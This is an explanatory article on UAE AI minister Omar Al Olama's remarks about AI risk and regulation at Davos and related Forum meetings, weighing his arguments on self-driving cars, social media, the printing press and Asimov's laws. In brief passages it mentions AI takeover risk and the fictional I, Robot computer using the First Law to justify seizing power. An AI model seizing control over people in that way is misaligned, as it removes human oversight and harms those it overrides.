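# Omar Sultan Al Olama's remarks on AI at Davos and other World Economic Forum meetings

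## Who is Omar Al Olama, and when did he speak at Forum meetings?

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He has held the AI portfolio since 2017 and speaks regularly at meetings of the World Economic Forum (the Forum), a Swiss-based organisation that brings together political and business leaders and is best known for its January meeting in Davos. At Forum meetings in 2024 and 2025, he talked about how dangerous AI is, when governments should start writing rules for it, what they got wrong about social media, and what a small, rich country could gain from AI.

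Some coverage of his remarks can mislead about dates and settings. The UAE's state news agency reported one discussion as though it were part of the Forum's own programme, but a media company had organised it. One headline about his views on ethics looks undated but is from 2022.

### The office

The biography on the World Economic Forum's website, *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, presents him as the world's first minister for AI. It reads like copy from his own office (it also calls him "the driving force behind the UAE's AI strategy"), so the "first" is best treated as his own claim, though there is no well-known rival for it. The government added the digital economy and remote work to his title in July 2020. In 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office. Those two jobs may give him more influence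 than the AI title, since they put him close to decision-makers. He is also deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, and chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy.

Al Olama trained in business, not technology. An older World Economic Forum biography lists a bachelor's degree in business administration and a diploma in project management, along with work on long-range government plans such as the UAE Centennial 2071 strategy. He didn't set out to be a politician either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth* quotes him telling a podcast, "I wanted to become the richest man in the world." The magazine gives his age as 35, so he was in his twenties when he became a minister.

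The official description of Al Olama's job, in the UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* (2025), focuses on AI adoption. He is to improve the government's performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors, and to raise the digital economy's contribution to GDP. The description doesn't give him the power to license an AI system, ban one or fine a developer. The achievements he listed in Davos in January 2024 fit that job: a course with the University of Oxford that more than 400 officials had completed, a yearly text message inviting everyone in the country to write a line of code, and AI lessons in schools from grade nine.

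Other people are responsible for much of the rest. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary-General of the UAE Cabinet, spoke in Davos in January 2026 about using AI to make the country's regulation more agile, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Falcon, the family of language models that made the UAE known in AI, came from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, whereas Al Olama's posts are federal or in Dubai. When a Davos moderator told him "you have built a model", "you" meant the country. It is unclear from these official descriptions how far his authority extends to Abu Dhabi's AI companies and institutes. This matters because much of the country's AI money and computing power is in Abu Dhabi. His calls for regulation are therefore safest to read as a well-placed official's advice to governments in general, not as a guide to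 what Emirati law was about to require.

### Official panels, side events and Dubai

The Forum organises and often records an official programme of panels at its Annual Meeting in Davos. In 2024 the meeting ran from 15 to 19 January. Whiting (2024) wrote in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, the Forum's round-up of the week, that barely an hour went by without someone mentioning AI. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that started the boom, was a little over a year old. European negotiators had agreed the EU's AI Act, the first broad law on the technology, in December 2023, but it did not enter into force until August 2024.

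The mood had also changed since the previous January. The Digital Watch Observatory's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025), which looks back over three years of AI debates there, describes the 2023 meeting as torn between seeing AI as a magical breakthrough and as a threat to humanity's existence. By 2024, talk of extinction had given way to talk of more ordinary risks and, quietly, of opportunities. So Al Olama was not at odds with the prevailing mood when he argued for embracing AI.

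His main appearance was on the official panel "Generative AI: Steam Engine of the Fourth Industrial Revolution" on 16 January. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, moderated. He spoke alongside Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, and the chief executives Julie Sweet of the consultancy Accenture, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Cristiano Amon of the chip designer Qualcomm. The World Economic Forum published a transcript of the whole session, which is the fullest source for what he said that week.

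He was on a second official panel the next day. The World Economic Forum's *Achieving Security and Cooperation in a Fractured World* lists it as "UAE: Navigating a Fragmented World", with two other Emirati ministers, Abdulla Bin Touq Al Marri (economy) and Thani Al Zeyoudi (foreign trade). The subject was trade and geopolitics. In Arab News' account, *Competition, credibility key amid geopolitical fragmentation* (2024), Al Olama brought up AI mainly as proof that the UAE does what it announces.

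"Making AI Work for the World", on 18 January, was a side event, meaning a discussion that another body holds in Davos during the week of the Forum's meeting. GZERO Media (2024) announced the time, moderator and speakers. GZERO, the media arm of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, ran the event with Microsoft, which sells AI and helped to choose the question. GZERO's founder, Ian Bremmer, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were both on the panel. The panel also included Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy.

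Press coverage blurred the difference. A report by WAM, the UAE's state news agency, carried in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, gave the location simply as the World Economic Forum and called the discussion "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Global Service". The report names Smith, Bremmer and Maydell, so this is almost certainly the GZERO event under another name, and anyone compiling Al Olama's appearances from headlines would count it twice.

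The Forum also meets outside Switzerland. Its Global Future Councils are 30 groups of experts from business, government, universities and civil society, who serve two-year terms. Their 2024 annual meeting took place in Dubai from 15 to 17 October, and the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils* (2024) shows that the UAE government helped to organise it. Al Olama spoke there as one of the hosts.

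He appeared at least twice on 16 October. The World Economic Forum's *World Experts Gather in Dubai to Tackle Global Crises* (2024) announced him for the opening press conference at 11:30, with Mirek Dušek, a Forum managing director, and Lauren Woodman, who co-chaired the council on data equity and AI governance. He also joined the opening plenary and presented the UAE as a place to build AI for the whole world, according to Zawya's *UAE is the bridge that will globalize AI* (2024).

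Alomar (2024) reported his best-known remarks from that day, which compared AI with social media, in *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*, an article for the Emirati newspaper *The National*. Alomar doesn't name the session, but the press conference is more likely than the plenary, because she also quotes Woodman, who was due at the press conference and doesn't appear in published accounts of the plenary.

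The Forum's website still has video pages for the sessions that lack a transcript. The World Economic Forum's *Davos AM24* (2024) covers the panel of 17 January 2024. Two pages titled *AMGFC Dubai 2024* cover the Dubai sessions, one for the press conference, in an Arabic version, and the other for the plenary.

He spoke in Dubai again a year later, at the opening plenary of the combined meetings on the Global Future Councils and cybersecurity. Khaleej Times' *How UAE's next decade will be run by digital-first natives* (2025) reported his speech on 15 October 2025. That date matches "day 2" in Mid-East.Info's *Digital Demand, Real-World Impact* (2025), which describes a meeting that ran from 14 to 16 October.

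| Date | Session | Organiser | Moderator | Others on stage | Surviving source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2024 | "Generative AI: Steam Engine of the Fourth Industrial Revolution", official panel, Davos | The Forum | Zanny Minton Beddoes | Mike Rounds, Julie Sweet, Arvind Krishna, Cristiano Amon | Transcript and audio from the World Economic Forum |
| 17 January 2024 | "UAE: Navigating a Fragmented World", official panel, Davos | The Forum | Not identified | Abdulla Bin Touq Al Marri, Thani Al Zeyoudi, Richard Quest, Ngaire Woods | Video from the World Economic Forum; report by Arab News |
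| 18 January 2024 | "Making AI Work for the World", side event, Davos | GZERO Media and Microsoft | Bianna Golodryga (CNN) | Ian Bremmer, Eva Maydell, Amandeep Singh Gill, Brad Smith | Video from GZERO Media |
| 16 October 2024 | Opening press conference, Global Future Councils, Dubai | The Forum with the UAE government | Not identified | Mirek Dušek, Lauren Woodman | Video from the World Economic Forum; probably the report by Alomar |
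| 16 October 2024 | Opening plenary, Global Future Councils, Dubai | The Forum with the UAE government | Not identified | Mirek Dušek, Masood Ahmed, Jane Burston, Tolu Oni | Video from the World Economic Forum; report by Zawya |
| 15 October 2025 | Opening plenary, Global Future Councils and Cybersecurity, Dubai | The Forum | Not identified | Not identified | Report by Khaleej Times |

### Did he speak in Davos in January 2025?

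No public record has turned up of Al Olama speaking about AI in Davos in January 2025. The Digital Watch Observatory's *State of Play* (2025) lists the Saudi minister Abdullah AlSwaha, but not Al Olama, among the speakers at the session on AI governance. Al Olama is also not among the listed speakers for "Can National Security Keep Up with AI?" or "AI: Lifting All Boats". Other Emirati officials spoke that week. Al Hammadi represented the UAE on "Governments, Rewired", a session about AI in public services, and Bin Touq Al Marri sat on an economic panel that the Digital Watch Observatory's *Hard Power* (2025) covers.

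The delegation reports don't help much. Dubai Media Office (2025) put the UAE's party at more than 100 people, led by Sheikha Latifa bint Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who chairs Dubai's culture authority, but named only her and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs. WAM's closing report, in Aletihad's *UAE concludes successful participation at WEF 2025* (2025), doesn't mention Al Olama.

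Al Olama may well have been in Davos in 2025. The UAE delegation was large enough to include a minister whom no reporter mentioned, and the country had its own pavilion there, with public sessions and media engagements. Interviews and side events are often poorly documented, so a quotation dated to that meeting could be genuine, but it needs a source that shows the date.

Arab News' *Protect role of ethics in AI future, UAE minister tells Davos* is dated 25 May 2022, so it does not fill the gap. It covers a panel called "Responsible AI for Societal Gains". Kriss Deiglmeier of the software company Splunk moderated, and the speakers included Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for warning that humans could lose control of AI. Al Olama complained that the people who decide whether to deploy AI usually know nothing about its ethics, and he was still making a version of this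 complaint in 2024.

### How far to trust the transcript

The Forum's transcript of the panel of 16 January 2024 is the best source available, but it is sloppy and puts several of Krishna's lines under Senator Rounds's name. The clearest case comes after Krishna recommends an "open ecosystem" for AI. Minton Beddoes asks whether he means an open international one or an open national one, and the transcript has Rounds answering that no digital technology stays inside a physical boundary. Minton Beddoes then remarks that the senator might disagree. A moment later "Rounds" refers to something "the senator talked about", and Minton Beddoes says she wants to get back to the senator, so the speaker must be Krishna.

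This error makes Rounds appear to argue both sides of the question within a minute, because he goes on to defend American restrictions on exporting advanced chips. The mix-up recurs at the end, where Minton Beddoes calls on "Arvind" and the transcript attributes his "Absolutely" to Rounds, who has already had his turn. The published speaker list also includes Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, who has no lines in the transcript.

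Al Olama's passages look safe from this. In nearly all of them, he is answering a question that Minton Beddoes puts to the "Minister" or continuing his previous answer. Single words are less reliable. The transcript has Rounds meeting with "a group of surgeons" who are plainly senators, and when Al Olama refers to what "the central nerve" said about AI's benefits, he must mean the senator. He also appears to describe a motto of building a responsible artificial intelligence nation "which extends our brain". The motto's initials spell BRAIN, and Arab News' *UAE leading world in AI implementation* (2024) reported that he called the idea "Brain", so he was probably explaining the acronym. It is worth checking the recording when an argument depends on one odd word.

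## What did he say about AI's dangers and how to regulate them?

Al Olama told his Davos audience on 16 January 2024 that AI could conceivably take over the world, but that the chance was very low for now. He seemed more worried that governments would ban something they didn't understand. Three days later he published an essay warning of an AI disaster on a scale nobody had ever seen. He called for regulation both times, but it is less clear when he thought governments should start and what rules he wanted.

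### The argument on the panel

He began by saying that AI carries a stigma no earlier technology had to overcome, because people grow up with *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Nuclear power may be a counterexample. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he accepted that AI could destroy humanity but called the chance "very low today" compared with the chance of the benefits.

That comparison leaves out how large the benefits and harms would be. Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of shortening everyone's commute and a 1% chance of killing a million people. The benefit is much more likely than the harm, but no sensible government would approve the system. The point about films doesn't help much either, because a fear that comes from a bad film can still be justified.

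He then said that industry has the experts, while a government's first reaction is to "put a tape around it" and ban it. He gave no example. The best-known one at the time was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. But the authority acted on privacy grounds and lifted the block after OpenAI made changes, so this isn't clearly a case of officials acting out of ignorance. Most governments had no law specific to AI in January 2024.

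He made the same complaint at the side event with Microsoft, which GZERO recorded on 17 January and premiered the next day. He said "certain players" were approaching AI with ignorance, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. He said countries couldn't regulate AI separately, but officials had to educate themselves before they could cooperate. GZERO Media's *AI for good, AI for bad* reports that he also wanted more content about AI's benefits to counter the scary films.

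On the panel he recommended that governments train officials, as the UAE was doing with Oxford, and start with uses that nobody objects to. His examples were oil and gas, climate change and traffic. Oil and gas is an odd choice for a list of uncontroversial uses, especially next to climate change, but the principle is sound because a badly timed traffic light is easier to fix than a wrongly refused medical treatment, and officials can learn from the mistake.

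The last step, Al Olama said, was for the UAE to work with the US and others on AI's harms, because it was "only a matter of time before we have a catastrophe". He compared AI to climate change, saying that both cross borders, are "a matter of time", and are too much for people to handle without AI's help.

This seems inconsistent with "very low today", though the two don't strictly contradict each other. He never said which catastrophe he meant, and it could be something other than a takeover, such as a huge cyberattack. Small risks also add up, so a 1% chance each year becomes an even chance after about 69 years. The bigger problem is that most of his advice wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Using AI to manage traffic in Dubai doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous system built elsewhere. Only his advice on international cooperation addresses that risk, and he didn't say what countries should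 agree on.

### The self-driving car example

Minton Beddoes asked what bigger countries could learn from the UAE. Al Olama answered that governments tend to overregulate when they face the unknown, and gave self-driving cars as an example. He said that in 2017 people warned that the cars would crash and kill people unless governments regulated them immediately. "Did we regulate self-driving cars? Not yet," he said. He added that the cars hadn't changed the world either, though he thought they would.

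He concluded from this that governments shouldn't jump into the hype, and that they lose interest quickly and need to follow through. The second point is a complaint about too little regulation.

The example is also factually wrong. California had required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014, and in 2018 it began allowing cars with nobody inside on its roads. Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017, the year he was talking about, to let drivers hand over control to an automated system. In 2021 it passed another law for driverless vehicles in approved areas. Dubai, where Al Olama ran the Crown Prince's Office, issued Law No. 9 of 2023, which requires operators to get a licence from the city's transport authority. He may have meant that the world had no common rules, which would be a fairer claim than the one he made.

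Self-driving cars had also hurt people. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another car had knocked her into its path. A California regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, less than three months before the panel at which he suggested that this kind of power didn't exist yet.

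Even a spotless record would have been weak evidence of safety, because there were so few cars. Waymo, the leading American operator, had driven about 7 million miles without a human driver by the end of October 2023. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, 7 million miles would produce about 0.09 deaths, so Waymo's cars would probably have killed nobody even if they were five times as deadly as ordinary traffic.

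The evidence is much better now. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities. In its own analyses of tens of millions of driverless miles, it reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Al Olama was right that the early alarm was overdone. But Waymo built its safety record in California under a permit system, so that record can't show that the cars would have been as safe without one. The rules clearly didn't stop the technology, and if anything, self-driving cars support the case for the proactive regulation he says he wants.

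### What the other speakers wanted

Krishna gave the most concrete answer on the panel. He said governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, with stricter rules for riskier uses. They should hold developers legally accountable if they misuse data or let people apply their models badly. They should also encourage an open ecosystem, so that the economic benefits spread. Amon agreed with him about openness and added that patents and other intellectual property should be protected.

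Regulating AI by use case suits most of what companies do with it. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans needs closer supervision than one that uses the same model to tidy up emails. This approach works less well when the danger comes from what a model can do for any user, or on its own, because there may be no approved use for a regulator to inspect. The EU's negotiators had faced this problem a month earlier. Their AI Act sorts uses by risk, as Krishna recommended, but also puts separate duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

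Krishna's second and third parts also conflict. If a company releases a model openly and a stranger modifies it to write malware, it is unclear which of them should be held accountable as the developer. IBM had a commercial interest in open AI, having launched an alliance for it with Meta the month before.

Sweet agreed with Al Olama that leaders who don't understand a technology "just try to regulate it", and said this was true of companies as well as governments. Accenture sells advice and training on AI, and she said 150 people had signed up for its workshops in Davos. But she did not oppose safeguards, saying that people talked about responsible AI for a reason, while nobody had needed to talk about a "responsible PC".

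Rounds described how US senators had tried to learn about AI before regulating it. He, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two other senators had held nine closed-door seminars where experts could disagree candidly about patents, copyright, health care and defence. He wanted incentives to keep development from slowing, but said the US shouldn't expose its citizens to "unbridled AI" without proper oversight. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap rather than a bill. This is the obvious risk with "understand first, then regulate". AI keeps changing, so there is always more to understand, and nobody has to decide when officials know enough.

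At the side event, Bremmer asked for something firmer than Al Olama did. Bremmer said no single rule would suit every sector, but he wanted companies to test AI's effects on society and on children before releasing it, according to GZERO Media's *On AI regulation, governments must step up to protect our social fabric*. Maydell's more immediate worry was that, with dozens of elections due in 2024, people could make and spread deceptive content faster than before, and that it would divide and radicalise voters, GZERO Media reported.

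The other two speakers worried more about who would miss out. Gill warned that leaving the Global South out of AI would deepen its distrust of richer countries. Smith thought constant talk about AI did poorer countries a disservice when many people there lacked electricity, broadband and devices, GZERO Media reports. The Stack's *Davos the tech side of things* reports that Smith also urged governments that week not to duplicate existing laws that already covered some of what AI does.

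Al Olama's call for cooperation matched the most popular answer in a poll of more than 2,500 GZERO readers. GZERO Media's *How is the world tackling AI, Davos' hottest topic?* reports that 45% wanted countries to develop a regulatory framework together. The respondents read a newsletter about international politics, so they are not a random sample of the public.

### A darker essay three days later

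His TIME essay of 19 January, *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), has a very different tone. He writes that the potential for harm is "colossal" and lists rogue AI paralysing critical infrastructure, deepfakes destroying trust in information, and cyberattacks that kill large numbers of people.

Al Olama argues that governments must not wait for an accident before they act on AI. He cites past disasters that forced them to act. The 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife led to standard phrases in air traffic control, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident led to a revision of international nuclear safety guidelines.

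He also attacks slow lawmaking, writing that an act that takes effect only "years down the line" is neither agile nor effective. He doesn't name the EU's AI Act, but he almost certainly had it in mind, since negotiators had agreed on it the month before and had staggered its obligations over several years. His criticism is partly fair, but companies need time to comply with a complicated law, and legislators can change one that falls behind. In July 2026, for example, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, told a UN meeting that the EU had just expanded the act to prohibit sexual deepfakes, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

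The beliefs he expressed in the essay and on the panel are compatible. "Very low" describes how likely a takeover is, while "colossal" describes how bad things could get, and many people who worry about AI believe both. He was also describing the risk "today". In the essay he compares current AI to travelling on horseback, with the aeroplane still to come, so he clearly expected the risk to grow.

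His alarm wasn't new either. Cabral (2023) reported in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* that he had warned in October 2023 of a major catastrophe if governments acted too slowly. His calmer tone at Davos may have been partly because he shared the stage with three chief executives who sell AI or the chips and advice that go with it.

The two positions are harder to combine as advice to governments. On the panel and at the side event, he said officials should educate themselves, avoid the hype and then regulate. In the essay, he said they need a new approach to governance now. The best way to reconcile these is probably for countries to agree quickly on a few simple principles and work out detailed laws later, as officials learn. The essay proposes something similar, with "universal basic laws for AI" on which countries would then build their own legislation.

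### Two patients and one treatment

Al Olama models these laws on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov invented for his science fiction stories in the 1940s. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to allow a human to come to harm. Al Olama prefers such simple rules to thousand-page policy documents. He tests the First Law on a case in which an AI faces two critically ill patients and there are resources to treat only one. He says the law would make the AI defer to a human, who would decide using medical ethics and judgment.

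The law as Al Olama states it doesn't settle what an AI should do when it has two patients and only one treatment. If the AI treats one patient, it allows the other to come to harm through inaction, and if it treats neither, it fails both. Al Olama's answer is that the AI should hand the decision to a doctor. But the doctor also has only one treatment, so one patient still goes without, and the AI has stood by when it could have treated that patient. All of these options break the law, and nothing in it favours handing the decision to a doctor.

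Read more generously, the law is an instruction to minimize harm. That rules out treating neither patient, but the other three options tie because each leaves one patient untreated. If finding a doctor takes ten minutes and both patients get worse in the meantime, deferring becomes the worst of the three. A ban on harm through inaction therefore pushes an AI to act, which is the opposite of what Al Olama wants.

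Asimov's Second Law, which tells robots to obey people, gets closer. A hospital could order its AI to leave such decisions to doctors. But then the restriction would come from the hospital's order rather than from the law, and Asimov made the Second Law give way whenever it conflicts with the First.

The example needs a rule about who has the authority to decide. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, stated one at the same meeting in July 2026. He said that in high-stakes decisions in health care, justice and policing, machines can inform, but "humans must decide and answer". Under that rule, a doctor would decide the case of the two patients. But the rule also needs a good deal of detail, such as which decisions count as high-stakes, which doctor decides and what happens when nobody is available, and adding it would bring back some of the thousand pages.

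On Tuesday he had blamed *I, Robot* for giving AI a bad name, but on Friday he recommended the laws that Asimov made famous in the book of that title. In the 2004 film, the central computer uses the First Law to justify seizing power, reasoning that it can't protect humans from harm while they are free to hurt themselves.

### What he has said since

By April 2025 he was putting more weight on the dangers of regulation. He told an audience in Dubai that he was "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" but that governments had to be careful not to overdo it, according to *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry* (Abbas, 2025). The UAE wanted to be a hub for accelerating AI, not for regulating it. But in another speech that week, Arabian Reseller reported, he said the country shouldn't compromise regulation for the sake of innovation. His cautionary tale was now the British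 car industry of the 1800s instead of Chernobyl and Tenerife.

He presumably meant the Locomotive Acts. The 1865 act limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not exempt lighter vehicles from most of these rules until 1896. It had written them for heavy steam engines, before the modern car existed, and its mistake was arguably keeping them for so long. The story therefore supports updating rules promptly, as he had urged in his essay, more than it supports having fewer of them.

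He has used the Ottoman Empire in the same way, blaming its technological stagnation on its resistance to the printing press, according to Digital Watch's *UAE AI Minister Omar Al Olama cautions against AI overregulation*. Historians dispute whether the sultans ever imposed a general ban on printing.

He was more pessimistic about power and less specific about rules in his speech to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026. He said that because AI agents now make decisions, people may come to describe AI as merciful or tyrannical, as they do rulers. He suggested three protections against tyranny, all taken from constitutional government: separation of powers, decentralisation and an independent judiciary.

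The analogy is loose. He used "separation of powers" to mean giving many people access to AI, but access doesn't let anyone overrule a company or government that misuses it. His example of decentralisation was the UAE's investment in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America, which spreads out the data centres but leaves the UAE with a stake in all of them. He pointed to institutions like the UN as the judiciary, but the UN has no court that can give orders to AI developers.

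He ended by asking delegates to be optimistic. The month before, the UN's scientific panel had warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, whether or not a person misused it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He may have been right when he called the risk "very low today" in 2024, but the panel was now taking it seriously.

*Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aletihad, 2026), which carries the state news agency's account, says he called for a shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes". The word "regulation" doesn't appear in the UN's machine-generated transcript of his speech. Speakers had only a few minutes each and could submit written statements, so the line may come from a longer text.

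If this is his view, it is hard to reconcile with the essay. Judging AI by its outcomes can work well when harms are small and frequent, because regulators can count them and penalise the companies responsible. With the disasters he described in 2024, regulators could act only after the damage was done.

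## What lesson did he draw from social media?

Al Olama thought governments had waited far too long to deal with social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. He put this most clearly on 16 October 2024, at the Forum's Global Future Councils meeting in Dubai. A year earlier he had warned against acting wrongly, saying that the Ottoman court held the Middle East back for two centuries by banning the printing press. He never explained how a government can tell which of these mistakes it is about to make.

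### The Dubai remarks

With AI, he said, there was no time "to wait for this to get out of hand". Social media "was a problem in 2008, 2007", he said, but governments were only now "talking about potential solutions", after people had seen its effects on politics and mental health.

Alomar reported that he wanted governments to set boundaries for AI early and decision-makers to know what was happening around them. He also wanted journalists to keep AI in public discussion so that governments could do more about it. "Boundaries" is Alomar's paraphrase and doesn't appear in the remarks she quotes, so it is weak evidence that he preferred the word to "rules".

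His dates are a little early for the harms he lists. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006 and added its like button in 2009, and most of the alarm about elections began in 2016. In 2007 people complained mainly about privacy, bullying and adults who used the sites to approach children.

Governments had gone beyond talking and acted on some of those complaints. In January 2008, the attorneys general of 49 American states got MySpace, then the country's largest social network, to promise new protections for children and to set up a task force on checking users' ages. Germany passed a law on illegal posts in 2017, the EU its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain its Online Safety Act in 2023. Governments responded early to the dangers they could see, but the dangers that bother Al Olama came later.

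The closest thing to a Davos version is from January 2021. The National's *Governments globally must create a safe digital space, UAE's AI minister says* covers a Forum session called "Shaping Empowered Data Societies", at which he called for more effort to balance society's interests with those of business. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2021* lists a second sitting of the same session, so the report almost certainly comes from the Davos Agenda, which the Forum held online from 25 to 29 January because of the pandemic (Di Caro, 2020, *How to follow The Davos Agenda*). The session was about the use of personal, commercial and government data, so he may not have had social media in particular in mind.

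### The printing press

On 28 November 2023, at a conference that *Fortune* magazine held in Abu Dhabi, Al Olama said the Middle East had "overregulated" the printing press by banning it for 200 years. He gave three reasons for the ban, according to *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023). Calligraphers feared for their jobs. Religious scholars feared that people would print fake Qurans and corrupt society, which he compared to misinformation. The sultan's advisers, who didn't know what the technology would do, wanted to ban it, see what happened to other societies and then reconsider.

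Hetzner dates the ban to 1515, under Selim I. Historians haven't found the text of that decree, and Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early 1500s. In 1727, Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to print non-religious books in Turkish, but they sold slowly, so a ban was probably not the only thing holding printing back.

Even if the story about the printing press were accurate, it would be hard to reconcile with his account of social media. In 2023 he presented the fear of misinformation as one of the court's bad reasons for banning the press, but in 2024 he gave the damage to politics as a reason why governments should have acted sooner on social media.

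He didn't dismiss the fear about jobs, though. He wanted governments to "reskill, retool, and retire" workers, that is, to train people for other jobs, give those who stay the tools to use AI well, and offer early retirement to those too old to retrain. He called this being "proactive rather than reactive", and a year later he used the same two words to describe his view of regulation.

The two stories can be reconciled. The sultans' mistake was to ban the press and not reconsider for two centuries, while modern governments let social media grow without looking closely enough at what it was becoming. On this reading, Al Olama wants governments to permit AI, watch it closely and keep adjusting the rules. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell an official how strict the first rule should be.

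### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. The term isn't Al Olama's, but it describes the tension between his two stories well.

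Social media was hard to regulate both early and late. The attorneys general of 2008 couldn't have written good rules for recommendation algorithms that hardly existed yet. By the time governments tried to regulate the platforms, the companies were "too big, too embedded, too essential", a former policy official at Twitter and Meta wrote in Fortune (2025).

Al Olama's remedies help with only part of this. Well-informed officials and inquisitive journalists will help a country notice harm sooner once it has started. But lack of training doesn't explain why officials in 2007 missed the coming effects on politics, since Facebook's own engineers missed them too.

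Collingridge proposed giving up on prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, while looking hard for signs of error. Boundaries without bans could work like that. For example, a government could make AI developers report serious accidents or carry insurance, and neither rule requires predicting what will go wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested compulsory insurance at a Davos roundtable that also discussed the lessons of social media, according to Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth*. Insurance would create a financial reason to look for dangers early. It would work less well for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for them and there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

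Al Olama may have had something like this in mind, but in his published remarks from Dubai he didn't say what developers should be forbidden to do, who would stop them, or what evidence should persuade a government to loosen a boundary that turned out to be a mistake. The last omission is the most surprising, given his story about the sultans.

He has since been more specific about one boundary. In October 2026 he said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). However, it is mostly up to other countries to set that boundary.

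### The same comparison in Davos

At the Davos side event where both men spoke, Bremmer compared AI with social media nine months before Al Olama did. Bremmer called for testing AI before its release and added that "we would've benefited from that with social media", GZERO Media reports.

Testing is more concrete than anything Al Olama proposed in Dubai, but it might not have revealed social media's harms. If Facebook had tested its site on a few thousand teenagers in 2007, it would probably have found that they liked it. A small trial can't reproduce much of the pressure on teenagers, which comes from all their classmates being on the same app, or show what happens to an election when half the country uses it. Trials are better at finding harms that appear quickly and in small groups.

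Nick Clegg, Meta's outgoing president of global affairs, made the comparison in Davos on 23 January 2025. Social media had "erupted incredibly quickly", he said, and it took "about a decade and a half" for laws and institutions to catch up, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Can National Security Keep Up with AI?* (2025). Al Olama cited about the same delay. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent part of that time lobbying to weaken the new laws.

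Clegg said both governments and companies had wanted the governance of AI to develop alongside the technology this time, which led to the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. But he also said it was hard to be early, giving the example of the EU, which was already working on its AI law when ChatGPT appeared and then had to "retrofit" it with many amendments. The European Commission had published its proposal in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and had planned for a different kind of AI.

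Clegg's successor, Joel Kaplan, was much less keen on acting early. He told a Davos panel in January 2026 that "imaginative policymakers" dwell on potential harms and neglect the benefits of innovation, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026). Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's minister of deregulation, agreed and said regulators should deal with problems as they arise.

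Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, had made a similar case at a Forum meeting in 2023. He said it would have been a big mistake to require driving licences when there were only two cars on the road, and that there has to be "at least a little bit of harm" before regulators can see the real problem. The Sociable quotes him alongside Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in Davos in 2024 that the world would no longer put up with products whose makers hadn't thought through safety.

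Schwarz's rule works for cars because a crash is easy to see and usually hurts only a few people. It would have worked badly for social media because, if the platforms did damage teenagers' mental health, they did it over years, with no single event for anyone to investigate.

### Why social media may be a poor guide

AI is a much broader technology than social media. A social network does a few things and makes most of its money from advertising, so a regulator who understands the feed and the adverts understands most of the business. A single language model can tutor a child, write malware or summarise a medical record. Clegg argued that it is "almost impossible" to guess the downstream risks of a technology this general. If he is right, early boundaries for AI are harder to draw than they would have been for Facebook.

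Social media's responsibility for the damage is also less certain than Al Olama suggested. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage depression it explains. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election and found no measurable effect on political polarisation. Three months is too short to rule out a slow effect. But if experts still disagree about the harm, a government acting in 2008 would have been guessing about it.

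In another way, the comparison makes AI look too safe. Rules for social media have achieved something even though they came late. European law now makes platforms explain how their algorithms recommend content and why they remove posts, as Tech Policy Press notes in an article on what AI companies should learn from the platforms' mistakes. But no late rule could undo the deadly cyberattacks that Al Olama described in his TIME essay. If he takes those attacks seriously, the essay's comparisons with aviation and nuclear power are better guides than the one with social media.

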